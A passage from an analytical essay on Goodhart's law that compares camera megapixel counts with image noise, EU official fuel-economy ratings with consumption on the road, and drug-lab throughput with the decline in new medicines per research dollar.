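| Signal-to-noise ratio per pixel | 1 | 0.71 |
| Diffraction spot at f/4 | 5.4 micrometres | 5.4 micrometres |
| Width of the spot in pixels | 2.6 | 3.7 |

Each pixel of the 12-megapixel version collects half as much light as a pixel of the 6-megapixel version, so its signal-to-noise ratio is lower by a factor of 1.41. The diffraction spot stays the same size, so it covers more pixels. Two points remain distinguishable until their spots overlap by about half, which at f/4 happens when the spots' centres are 2.7 micrometres apart. The 6-megapixel sensor's pixels are already smaller than that, so dividing them mostly produces more samples of the same blur.

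Smaller apertures make diffraction worse. The photography site diglloyd describes a snapshot for which a 6-megapixel compact camera chose f/11, and diffraction limited the detail to about 2.1 megapixels' worth. Clark points out, however, that smaller pixels don't reduce the detail in the picture as a whole and only lower the contrast between adjacent pixels. Diffraction can therefore keep extra pixels from adding detail, but the claim that they do harm has to rest mainly on noise.

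### The campaign for six megapixels

*The megapixel myth*, a February 2004 web article, compared megapixels to the "megahertz myth" about processors. Its main target was Sony's new DSC-F828, which had 8 megapixels on a small sensor. Each pixel had about an eighth the area of a pixel in Canon's Digital Rebel, a similarly priced 6-megapixel camera with a much larger sensor. The article called the Sony's noise "abysmal in anything but bright sunlight" and advised buyers of cheap compacts to get no more than 2 or 3 megapixels.

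Some companies raised their advertised megapixel counts without changing the sensor, an example of Goodhart's law. Fuji marketed a sensor with 6 million pixels as producing 12-megapixel images, because software filled in the missing values by interpolation. Foveon stacked three light-sensitive layers at each of 3 million locations. It originally called this a 3-megapixel sensor, but competition pushed it to count every layer.

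Reviewers' complaints about noise may have hurt sales of the 8-megapixel compacts. *Is "7" The Megapixel Lucky Number?*, a 2005 Shutterbug test, lists bad reviews among the possible reasons for their decline, along with size, weight, price and electronic viewfinders. The 7-megapixel models it tested had sensors of the same size with a million fewer pixels.

The best measurements came from Image Engineering, a German laboratory that tested cameras for the magazines *Color Foto* and *c't*. Its head, Wueller, described them in a 2006 conference paper, *Evaluating Digital Cameras*. The laboratory photographed a chart of nine star-shaped patterns, whose spokes get finer towards the centre, and found the point where the contrast between light and dark fell to 10 percent. Among 17 compacts with 4, 6 or 8 megapixels, some 4-megapixel cameras resolved more detail than some 6-megapixel ones, and the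 6- and 8-megapixel cameras overlapped even more. Detail did not keep pace with pixel count, because the average camera fell further short of the finest pattern its grid could in principle record as the number of pixels rose.

Noise was the more serious criticism, but Wueller didn't chart it against pixel count in the same way. He did show how makers used filters to reduce it. In a picture from a Fujifilm compact, the filter had kept the sharp edges of buildings and signs but removed the faint texture of the trees. Wueller wanted small cameras to stay at their current pixel counts and better cameras to get larger sensors.

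In late 2007 the laboratory Image Engineering used a website to promote 6-megapixel compacts to the public. *Digital Cameras* (2007), a blog post, copied part of the site's text on 26 December, and GlobalSpec's *More MP isn't necessarily better for digital cameras* (2007) reported the claim to engineers two days later. *best digital pics with 6 megapixel* (2008) contains a fuller copy. The laboratory wrote that picture quality had fallen steadily since 6-megapixel cameras appeared in 2004. It found that the 8-megapixel models of 2005 produced "extreme picture errors" (noise) in low light and coloured fringes along high-contrast edges. It said that 10- and 12-megapixel cameras were worse, and that software had only partly repaired the damage. It blamed a cycle in which people bought the cameras with the most pixels, so makers kept adding them.

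This verdict rested on sample photographs rather than figures, so it is much weaker evidence than the resolution tests. The slogan also fitted poorly with the laboratory's own advice to keep pixels at least 3 micrometres wide. According to the site's table, 6 million pixels of that size need a "2/3-inch" sensor, which has more than twice the area of the common 1/2.5-inch type. The smaller sensor has room for only 2.7 million.

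A 2006 test suggested that extra megapixels often make no visible difference, even in large prints. The technology columnist David Pogue showed volunteers 16-by-24-inch prints made at 5, 8 and 13 megapixels. According to the result quoted in The Jaded Developer (2007), about 95 percent gave up trying to tell them apart, even with their faces against the paper, and only one person ranked them correctly. diglloyd (2006) objected that nobody knew whether the original had been sharp, and that a baby picture is an undemanding subject. Both objections are fair if the question is whether 13 megapixels can ever show more than 5, but they matter less for family pictures, which are often slightly blurred and often have similarly undemanding subjects.

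### Retreats by makers, and a new score

Nikon announced the D3, a professional camera, in August 2007. According to *Nikon D3 Officially Announced* (Reagan, 2007), it had 12.1 megapixels on a sensor the size of a 35 mm film frame, so each pixel was about 8.4 micrometres wide. Nikon's stated reason for the design, as reported by Reviewed (2007), was that sports and press photographers were asking for higher ISO sensitivity, which lets them work in dimmer light. According to Nikon's own history, the 24.5-megapixel D3X followed in December 2008, giving the company one model for speed and dim light and another for detail.

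In August 2009, Canon cut the resolution of its top compact camera from about 15 megapixels in the PowerShot G10 to 10 in the G11, while keeping the sensor the same size (Reviewed, 2009). TechRadar's *Canon G11 compact loses five megapixels* listed the new camera at £570, when the G10 was selling for about £360. Canon's announcement, in CreativePro's *Canon Announces the PowerShot G11*, promised an improvement in noise of up to two stops, equivalent to four times as much light.

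Fewer pixels can explain only part of the gain Canon claimed. Going from 14.7 to 10 megapixels gives each pixel 1.47 times as much light, or just over half a stop more. If Canon's figure was right, most of the gain came from a better sensor and better processing, which might have improved a 15-megapixel camera as well. Van den Hamer found that the G11 scored higher than the G10 on an independent test, but the better sensor and processing could also explain that result.

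That test came from DxO Labs, a French imaging company, which was publishing sensor measurements for many cameras by January 2009. DXOMARK describes its overall score as the average of three parts:

- colour depth, for portraits;
- dynamic range, for landscapes;
- the highest ISO setting that still gives acceptable pictures, for sports. The signal must be about 32 times the noise, with minimum levels of dynamic range and colour.

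DXOMARK adjusts every result to an 8-megapixel print of 8 by 12 inches and leaves resolution out of the score.

This was a much better guide than megapixels for people choosing between expensive cameras. It did little for buyers of ordinary compacts, because the test needs unprocessed "raw" files, which most compacts couldn't save. The megapixel also kept its appeal. In December 2012 the same organisation introduced a measure of lens sharpness called the "Perceptual Megapixel". Neocamera's *DxOMark introduces the Perceptual Megapixel* (2013) explains that the organisation chose units the public already knew.

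The warning, from February 2004, is the firmest of the four dates. Image Engineering's account puts the onset in the same year, but nobody had published yearly measurements of compact cameras' picture quality that could confirm it. The admission came with the G11 in 2009, more than five years after the warning, compared with about three years at Intel. A camera that takes noisy pictures still sells well, unlike a processor that overheats, and *The megapixel myth* observed that makers seldom published sample pictures taken in dim light. Only enthusiasts replaced the megapixel count as their metric.

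### Noise per pixel and noise per picture

The critics mostly judged noise pixel by pixel, as it appears when someone enlarges a picture on a screen until every pixel shows. A print or a full-screen view has a fixed size, and if the file has more pixels than that size requires, software merges them, which also averages out noise.

Suppose one large pixel catches 10,000 photons. Its noise is 100, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 100. Cut it into four, and each small pixel catches 2,500 photons with noise of 50, for a ratio of only 50. Now add the four together. The signal is 10,000 again. Independent random errors add as squares, so the combined noise is

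√(50² + 50² + 50² + 50²) = 100,

and the ratio is back to 100. The sensor's total area and the light from the lens determine the noise in a picture at a given size. The number of pixels makes no difference in this ideal case, and the finer grid keeps its extra detail for anyone who wants a larger print.

DxO Labs used this argument to defend high-resolution cameras, in a passage quoted in Mighty Imaging's *More resolution = less noise* (2009), and several comparisons support it. Van den Hamer reports that a Phase One professional camera back got the same DxOMark score at its full 60 megapixels as when it combined pixels to give 15. Clark reduced a picture from a camera with small pixels to match one from a camera with pixels 2.6 times the area. The signal-to-noise ratios agreed to within 1 percent, and the camera with small pixels also recorded fainter stars. RedShark News describes a test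 by the review site DPReview in which pictures from 12- and 61-megapixel Sony cameras had noise that looked very similar at equal print size, but the 61-megapixel picture had more detail.

But all of those cameras have large sensors, and the campaign was about compacts. Neocamera's *Noise-Density Illustrated* used a compact, a 12-megapixel Fuji, and its pictures became less noisy when the site reduced them to 6 megapixels and then to 3. At 6 megapixels they were better than those from every other ultra-compact except earlier Fujis in the same series. Some of those earlier Fujis had 6 megapixels, so the test doesn't show whether doubling the count improved Fuji's pictures in dim light.

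Averaging works less well when pixels are very small or the electronics are poor. Reading out a pixel adds a small error of its own, however little light the pixel caught, and four pixels mean four such errors. Take a dark corner of a picture where a large pixel would catch 100 photons. If each reading adds an error of 4 electrons, which is about what Clark measured in the Canon compact, the large pixel has a signal-to-noise ratio of

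100 / √(100 + 4²) = 9.3,

while four small ones together manage

100 / √(100 + 4 × 4²) = 7.8.

The small pixels lose 16 percent. With an error of 1 electron per reading, they would lose only 1.5 percent, and in bright light the loss is negligible either way.

Small pixels also lost light. In sensors of that period, light had to pass down a narrow shaft through layers of wiring before it reached the sensitive surface. *Does resolution really increase image quality?* (Tisse, Guichard and Cao, 2008) puts the loss for light arriving at an angle of 20 degrees at 35 to 40 percent in pixels 3.2 micrometres wide, and at more than 75 percent in pixels 1.45 micrometres wide. Averaging pixels could not recover that light. Nor could it restore the texture of Wueller's trees in a compact that saved only processed pictures, because the camera's noise filter had already removed it.

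In 2005, the critics had a real case against small-sensor cameras in dim light, but it weakened as the electronics improved. Clark changed his mind for this reason, writing in the 2016 revision of his article that ten years earlier he would have chosen the camera with fewer, larger pixels, but would now choose the one with more.

### Pixel binning and phones

Tisse and colleagues at DxO Labs tried to find the best pixel size for phone cameras. To measure how much information a sensor captured, they multiplied the number of points it could effectively resolve by the number of bits needed to record the grey levels it could distinguish at each point. Among five commercial sensors, 1.75-micrometre pixels captured hardly more information than 2.2-micrometre pixels over the same area. Two makers' sensors with identical 1.75-micrometre pixels differed by more, about 20 percent. The researchers concluded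 that pixels had already reached their best size and that further shrinking was unlikely to help, even if a camera combined the smaller pixels in groups of four.

Combining pixels in this way is called pixel binning, and this is where the forecast failed. Image Sensors World's *3um Pixel* (2008), a blog post answering the 6-megapixel campaign, was more accurate. According to the post, 3 micrometres might be about right for the sensors then on sale, but probably not for long, because binning and other improvements were on the way. Engineers later moved the wiring behind the light-sensitive layer and built barriers between pixels, which cut the losses that Tisse and colleagues had measured. Phone sensors went from 24 to 200 megapixels in under five years, with pixels as small as 0.56 micrometres, and picture quality kept improving.

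The modest version of the "megapixel myth" still holds. Once a camera has enough pixels for its owner's prints or screens, a higher count is a poor guide to picture quality, and sensor area, lens and processing matter more. The stronger version, that more pixels make a picture worse, was partly true of compacts in dim light for some years but is wrong as a general rule. More pixels can still slightly reduce quality at the extremes. Canon Rumors' *Canon R6 Mark III High ISO and Dynamic Range* found that a recent camera with many more pixels than its rivals was noisier from about ISO 51,200, a setting for near darkness, but by less than one stop. A commenter on the Image Sensors World post argued in 2008 that any "sweet spot" depends on how much weight each kind of quality gets, and sports and landscape photographers would indeed weigh them differently.

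Phones of 2025–26 use high pixel counts mainly to produce pictures with fewer pixels. Samsung's Galaxy S25 Ultra has a 200-megapixel main camera but saves 12-megapixel pictures by default, combining, or binning, each block of 16 pixels under a single-colour filter. Its pixels are 0.6 micrometres wide, so each block is 2.4 micrometres across, not far below the 3 micrometres that Image Engineering recommended. The sensor covers about 72 mm², nearly three times the area of the compact sensor in the earlier example, so this phone has the larger sensor Wueller asked for. Apple's iPhone 17 Pro has 48-megapixel cameras and normally saves 24-megapixel pictures, blending a low-noise binned picture with a more detailed full-resolution one.

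In bright light, the phone can also skip the binning and crop the middle of the sensor, which gives a modest zoom without a second lens. At the S25 Ultra's f/1.7 aperture, the diffraction spot is about 2.3 micrometres wide, almost exactly the width of one 16-pixel block. The full 200 megapixels can therefore add some detail to a sharp, well-lit picture, but far less than 16 times as much.

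## Official fuel ratings and consumption on the road

Since 2001, European drivers have logged how much fuel their cars burn. Their records suggest that drivers got little more than a third of the improvement in fuel consumption that official ratings showed for new cars between 2001 and 2017.

The headline metric is the grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) a car emits per kilometre in an official laboratory test. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of CO2, and a litre of diesel about 2.6, so the CO2 rating also indicates how much fuel the car used in the test. The user is someone who buys a new car and pays for its fuel, and the outcome measure is how much fuel the car burns on the road.

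### The laboratory test

Until 2017 the figure came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. The car ran on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes and 11 kilometres. The car averaged about 34 km/h and stood still for nearly a quarter of the time. A fixed routine makes cars comparable, but the UK's Committee on Climate Change (2015) noted that carmakers did most of the testing themselves and that nobody officially re-checked the results on the road.

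In 2009, after about ten years of voluntary commitments with little progress, the EU set binding limits on the average official CO2 emissions of all the new cars a company sells in a year. This made lower official figures worth a great deal of money. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) reports that official emissions then fell by about 3 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent before. Carmakers met the 2015 target of 130 g/km two years early. Many countries also taxed cars by their official CO2 emissions, so a low figure helped to sell them.

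Under the current rules, a company that misses its target pays €95 for each gram over the target, multiplied by the number of new cars it registered that year. In *Good on Paper*, an analysis on a personal website, LeRaffl (2026) calculates that a company that sells a million cars and misses by 5 grams would owe €475 million.

### Permitted ways to lower the figure

The rules left carmakers several ways to improve the result without improving the car:

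- They supplied the "road load" values, which set how hard the rollers resist in order to imitate air drag and tyre friction. Regulators did not verify these values or publish them.
- They could prepare the car favourably, for example by starting with a fully charged battery, so that the engine spent less fuel on recharging it.
- They could run the test at any temperature from 20 to 30°C, which is warmer than most European driving. Warm engines and oil waste less energy.
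- They could declare a CO2 figure up to 4 percent below the one the laboratory measured.
- They could leave the air conditioning and entertainment systems off.

Some real fuel-saving technology also did better in the test than on the road. A stop/start system switches off the engine when the car is stationary, so it saves more in a test with long stops than on a motorway.

*From Laboratory to Road* (2017), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, collects estimates of how much these practices mattered. One study it cites attributes more than a third of the difference between official and road emissions to road-load values, and another attributes more than half to test tolerances and flexibilities. The estimates come from different methods and may overlap, so adding them is risky, but both leave a fairly small share for equipment such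 as air conditioning. The companies that ran the official tests also had a reason to be lenient, because carmakers chose and paid them.

### Fuel records from 1.3 million cars

The ICCT's first report, in 2012, used records for 28,000 cars from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers enter their mileage and every tank of fuel. By the 2019 edition, Tietge and colleagues had about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. These included similar websites, company fuel cards, leasing fleets, and road tests by magazines and motoring clubs. For each car they calculated

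gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions.

The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption for new cars in Europe grew from 8 percent in 2001 to 39 percent in 2017. The 2017 figure combines the average across sources for private cars, 36 percent, with the average for company cars, 42 percent. The two averages have equal weight because each group makes up about half of new car sales.

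The peak gap between official and on-road fuel consumption differs between editions of *From Laboratory to Road*. The 2015 edition (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) estimated a gap of 40 percent for 2014. The 2017 edition estimated 42 percent for 2016, which the 2019 edition revised to 40 percent. The rise itself is much more certain than any single figure because it appears in all 15 sources.

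The average new car of 2017 officially used 5.1 litres per 100 kilometres, and the 39 percent gap added about 2 litres to that on the road. A typical driver covering 15,000 kilometres a year therefore used about 300 extra litres, which cost about €390 at €1.30 a litre.

Tietge and colleagues also estimated average road emissions for all new cars by applying the Spritmonitor gap to the official EU average. For 2001, 170 g/km and a gap of 7 percent give 182 g/km. For 2017, 119 g/km and a gap of 37 percent give 163 g/km. The official average therefore fell by 51 grams and the road average by 19, so about 37 percent of the official improvement reached drivers. The same yearly figures give these shares for shorter periods:

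| Period | Official fall, g/km | Estimated fall on the road, g/km | Share reaching the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 2007–2010 | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| 2010–2017 | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| 2001–2017 | 51 | 19 | 37% |

Road emissions fell more slowly than official values. The binding limits seem to have helped at first, since road emissions fell fastest between 2007 and 2010. After 2010, the decline nearly stalled, at less than 1 gram a year. The estimate may slightly overstate the improvement on the road, because Spritmonitor covers mostly private cars, and company cars had larger gaps between official and road emissions. TNO (2023), a Dutch research institute, used fuelling records from the Netherlands and found that about half of the change in official values occurred on the road.

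The gap stopped growing after 2015. Tietge and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a pause in regulatory pressure once carmakers had met the 2015 target, fewer sales of diesel cars (which had larger gaps), and closer public scrutiny. Carmakers may also have run out of ways to lower the official result.

### Driving habits and air conditioning

People don't drive the way cars are driven in laboratory tests, and *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the research, confirms that driving behaviour and traffic strongly affect consumption. When the Spanish motoring site km77.com lowered the top speed in its road test, the gap for cars tested both ways shrank by 18 percentage points. Driving habits can therefore explain much of a constant gap, but they could explain its growth only if they had got steadily worse for about 15 years.

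The evidence suggests that changes in driving style do not explain the growing gap between official and on-road fuel consumption. Among Spritmonitor users, who describe their own driving style, those who drove economically had gaps about 7 percentage points smaller than those with a balanced style, while fast drivers had gaps 9 points larger. The gap grew in all three groups, and the mix of styles hardly changed. The Swiss motoring club TCS provides a stricter check because it has used professional drivers since 1996 and reports that their driving has not changed. It tests only about 20 models a year, so its results fluctuate, but its gap rose from zero in 1996 to 35 percent in 2017.

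Air conditioning is a better explanation for the growing gap between official and on-road fuel consumption, because it became almost universal in new cars but stayed off during the official test. It must account for some of the growth. However, the gap differed widely between makers even though nearly all of them fitted air conditioning. In 2017, Honda and Mazda had gaps of 24 percent in the Spritmonitor data, compared with a market average of 37 percent.

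The timing also suggests that design and testing mattered more than drivers. A model's gap typically jumped when a new version arrived and then levelled off, as the Volkswagen Passat's did after its 2010 facelift and again after its 2014 redesign. Drivers don't all change their habits when a new model comes out. But new versions brought new equipment as well as new test results, so the jumps alone can't show how much each contributed.

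The percentage gap grew partly because official figures fell. Even if road driving always added the same number of grams, that amount would be a larger percentage of a lower official figure. But the ICCT found that the difference itself also grew, from 12 g/km in 2001 to 49 in 2016, which falling official figures do not explain. Measured against the official average of 2001, the gap would still have risen from 7 to 29 percent, compared with the 40 percent observed. Falling official figures therefore explain about a third of the growth in the percentage.

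### Optimising for a test and cheating on it

In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected laboratory tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during them. The scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Limits on these gases apply to every car, while CO2 limits apply to a company's average. A car can burn little fuel and still emit a lot of nitrogen oxides, so the defeat device does not explain the gap between official and on-road fuel consumption.

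The methods also differed. A car with a defeat device behaves differently when it detects a test, which is illegal. With the NEDC flexibilities, carmakers arranged the most favourable test conditions that the rules allowed or that nobody checked. Some road-load values may have broken the rules, but companies could widen the gap considerably without doing so, so punishing cheats would not have closed it. Goodhart's law covers both kinds of behaviour, and the difference also matters when AI developers train towards a benchmark.

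### A new test

The replacement was the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a more realistic driving pattern. The EU was already preparing the change before the Volkswagen scandal, although Clean Energy Wire (2024) describes it as following the scandal. According to the High Level Group of Scientific Advisors' *Closing the gap between light-duty vehicle real-world CO2 emissions and laboratory testing* (2016), an EU regulation of 2014 had signalled that CO2 targets after 2020 would use the new test.

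It is hard to say exactly when the gap between official and on-road fuel consumption began. The Swiss tests suggest the late 1990s, and the ICCT's records show the gap widening through the 2000s, with faster growth after 2007. Experts were warning of the problem by 2011, when independent researchers reported higher road loads than carmakers had submitted. The ICCT described the growing gap in 2012, and the Commission's scientific advisers agreed in November 2016 that carmakers had increasingly exploited the test. The Commission acknowledged the problem in June 2017 by adopting the WLTP rules, which raised cars' official figures. The new test applied to new models from that September and to all new cars a year later.

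About five or six years passed between the warning and the admission, roughly as long as for cameras and about twice as long as at Intel. The delay was probably partly because the metric was written into law. Intel could cancel a chip on its own, but changing the fuel test required agreement among governments whose carmakers benefited from the old one.

The new test, WLTP, closed much of the gap between official ratings and consumption on the road. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) found in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* that the gap for cars registered in 2018 was 30 percent under the old NEDC ratings but only about 8 percent under WLTP. The WLTP gap then grew, reaching about 12 percent in 2023 in the Spritmonitor data, and levelled off in 2024.

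### Meters in every new car

Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have carried meters that record their total fuel use and distance travelled. Garages and inspection centres can read the meters if the owner agrees, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. Because drivers don't have to log their own fuel use, there is much less concern that the data come from unusual drivers. The latest dataset from the European Environment Agency covers 9.0 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024.

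The Commission published its first results in March 2024. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports a gap of 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesel cars registered in 2021. Díaz and colleagues later used data from about 8 million cars, weighted to match actual registrations. Excluding plug-in hybrids, they found a gap of 18 percent for 2021 and 19 percent for 2023. The increase is small, and it is uncertain because the 2023 sample covers only 13 percent of those cars. The gaps are larger in the meter data than in the Spritmonitor data, probably because the meter data include many more company cars.

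Official average emissions fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while estimated road emissions fell by 15 percent. Nearly all of the road improvement came from people buying battery-electric cars. Among cars with engines, including plug-in hybrids, official emissions fell by 16 percent, but road emissions fell by only 1 percent.

### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine that takes over when the battery runs down. Its official figure depends on a "utility factor", the share of driving that the rules assume takes place in battery mode:

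official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode.

LeRaffl gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing in battery mode and 160 g/km in engine mode. With a utility factor of 75 percent, its official figure is 40 g/km. With a utility factor of 25 percent, the same car's figure would be 120 g/km.

The rules have assumed far too much electric driving for plug-in hybrids. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculates that they assumed an 84 percent electric share for cars registered between 2021 and 2023, while the cars' meters recorded 27 percent. Many owners charge less often than the rules assume. The engine also starts in battery mode when the electric motor is too weak, so these cars emitted 68 g/km of CO2 even in that mode. Díaz and colleagues found that the average gap between official and real-world emissions grew from 265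 percent in 2021 to 401 percent in 2023, so the 2023 cars emitted about five times their official figure.

The gap between official and on-road emissions is wider in the newest data. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 24 g/km of CO2 in the official test and 145 g/km on the road, compared with 28 and 138 for those registered in 2023. The rating improved by about 15 percent in a year while actual emissions rose by 5 percent. Conventional cars emitted 169 g/km on the road, only 24 more than the plug-in hybrids. T&E's *Still smoking* attributes the widening gap largely to heavier, more powerful cars that have longer electric ranges but electric motors too weak for them.

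The EU reduced the assumed electric share in 2025 and had planned another cut for newly approved models from 29 November 2026. The first cut seems to have encouraged better designs. According to *Still smoking*, longer electric ranges offset three-quarters of the resulting rise in official CO2 for upgraded models. But Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the day before the second cut was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. The Commission argued that the delay would encourage longer ranges and give carmakers time to invest, and Germany's car industry association welcomed it. The formula assumes more electric driving for cars with longer ranges, so the delay covers the models that benefit most from that assumption. A committee of EU member states is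 due to vote on 8 December 2026.

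## Laboratory throughput and new medicines

Between 1950 and 2010, drug companies gained tools that worked hundreds or thousands of times faster than the ones they replaced, but the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about a hundredfold.

The headline metric is laboratory throughput, the number of compounds a laboratory can make or test with a given amount of time or money. The public never followed it as closely as megapixels, but research managers did, and companies bought faster tools largely because they expected them to yield more medicines. The user is whoever pays for the research and wants a drug that works in patients. The outcome measure is the number of new drugs regulators approve per inflation-adjusted dollar of research.

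### How a compound becomes a medicine

Many drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists test a large collection of compounds for ones that bind to it, then modify the best. Researchers test the remaining compounds in disease models, which are cells and animals that imitate the disease. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I mainly checks safety and dose in a few people, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The company then applies to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

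Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, and only about 10 percent of the drugs that enter Phase I win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of laboratory methods. Failures account for about 75 percent of the cost. Faster screening therefore saves little money directly, much as Amdahl's law would suggest, and helps mainly if it sends better candidates into the trials.

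### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year by the drug and biotechnology industries' research spending, adjusted for inflation. The count included both chemical compounds and biologics (drugs that living cells produce, such as antibodies). From 1950 to 2010, approvals per dollar halved about every nine years, falling by a factor of about 100. They called the pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

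Drug approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, so output per dollar fell because spending rose.

The 2012 paper contrasted this decline with progress in laboratories. Through the 1980s and 1990s, new methods multiplied the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure took at most a thousandth of the labour it had taken fifty years earlier, and DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Most of these gains came after the decline began, so they can't have started it, but they did not stop it.

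Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes, which Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, summarises:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with every good old one, and most of the old ones are now cheap.
- The cautious regulator. Each drug scandal tightens the safety rules, which rarely loosen again.
- The "throw money at it" tendency. Companies met problems by adding staff and budget, because research had paid so well in the past.
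- The "basic research–brute force" bias. People overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening improve the odds that a compound will be safe and effective in humans.

Scannell still thinks the list is broadly right for 1950 to 2010, but would now describe the last item differently.

### Predictive validity

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) treats drug research as a series of decisions about which compounds to keep. Each test before human trials is used to predict whether a compound will help patients. A test has high predictive validity if it ranks compounds in nearly the same order as patients' results would. Scannell and Bosley measure this with a correlation, r, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a test no better than chance.

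A simple case shows why r matters so much. Suppose a company tests N compounds and develops the one with the highest score. Measure both the score and the compound's true quality in standard deviations from the average, and assume they jointly follow a bell-curve distribution. Then

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the score. Choosing the top score doesn't improve the noise, so the expected quality of the chosen compound is

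r × E[max of N],

where E[max of N] is the average value of the highest of N scores. For 100 compounds it is about 2.5, and for 10,000 about 3.85.

A laboratory that runs a good test (r = 0.8) on 100 compounds can therefore expect its top-scoring compound to have a quality of about 2.0. With a poor test (r = 0.4), a laboratory can expect only about 1.5, even if it tests 10,000 compounds. It would have to test about two million to match the first laboratory.

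| Compounds tested | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

At 10,000 compounds and r = 0.4, testing ten times as many adds about 0.2 to the winner's quality, while raising r to 0.5 adds nearly 0.4. Scannell and Bosley reach a similar result by calculating what share of the compounds that pass a test would succeed in patients, when good compounds make up 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 of the starting set. Over much of the range they tried, adding 0.1 to r improved that share more than a tenfold rise in throughput did. When r was very low, throughput made hardly any difference. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in r as experimental noise but regard a tenfold gain in throughput as large.

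Using several weaker tests is a poor substitute for using one good test. In one of their examples, a tenth of all compounds are good and each test passes the top-scoring tenth of the compounds it receives. A single test that correlates 0.9 with the outcome finds one good compound for every 14 screened. With two tests in a row that each correlate 0.7, it takes 33 compounds to find a good one, and with three that each correlate 0.6, it takes 70. A second test can make decisions worse if it mostly agrees with the first but poorly predicts how patients respond. A laboratory that validates its new test against its old one may miss this problem.

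The formula alone does not explain Eroom's law. If r stays constant, testing more compounds always helps at least a little, so something else must have got worse. Even a small drop in r would be enough. Going from 10,000 compounds to 100,000 brings no benefit if r falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

### Why validity might have fallen

Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the best disease models drop out of use because they succeed. Tests on animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted human results well, so researchers used them to find effective drugs. Once the patents expired, those drugs became cheap generics, and there was little profit in looking for better ones. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the models are poor. Poor models can stay in use for decades because they rarely lead to the cure that would make them unnecessary.

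Companies also seem to have given up validity for speed. Scannell describes how a team that included the pharmacologist James Black looked for drugs to reduce stomach acid in the early 1970s. They tested only a few compounds, slowly and expensively, in live animals, but each test showed a drug's effect on acid, its side effects and how the body handled it. By the 1990s, the usual approach was to pick one protein and first optimise how tightly compounds bound to it. Some of these compounds had other flaws too serious to fix later, which is a fairly pure case of Goodhart's law.

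The incentives favoured throughput too. Managers can count compounds, but they can only make an educated guess about the validity of a new model. Scientists often know that their models are weak, but worry that admitting it will get their programmes cut. And a company that pays for a better model may not keep the benefit. Cancer researchers told Scannell that as soon as they published early trial results, competitors could pursue the same target without having paid for the model that found it.

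All this is plausible, but nobody has tracked r over the decades. To measure it properly, researchers would have to give patients the rejected compounds as well as the chosen ones. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research led to randomised trials in humans. This is some indirect evidence that the models have low validity, but it doesn't show whether validity has declined. Scannell and Bosley's mathematics shows that a decline too small for anyone to notice could have cancelled a large gain in speed.

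### Regulation, harder diseases and the value of a drug

Some of the extra cost paid for stronger evidence and better protection for patients. The United States tightened its drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers had experimented on patients in ways that Scannell thinks may have been extremely productive but would cause horror today. A modern approval rests on much more evidence than one from 1960, but each counts as one drug in Eroom's law.

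Regulation could therefore account for a good part of the rise in cost. It is hard to say how much, because a stricter regulator and a worse laboratory test would both make more drug candidates fail in trials. If the regulator raises its standards, fewer compounds meet them, so a larger share of those chosen by a test with the same r will fail. The failure rate is higher than it was in the 1970s, and either cause could explain the increase.

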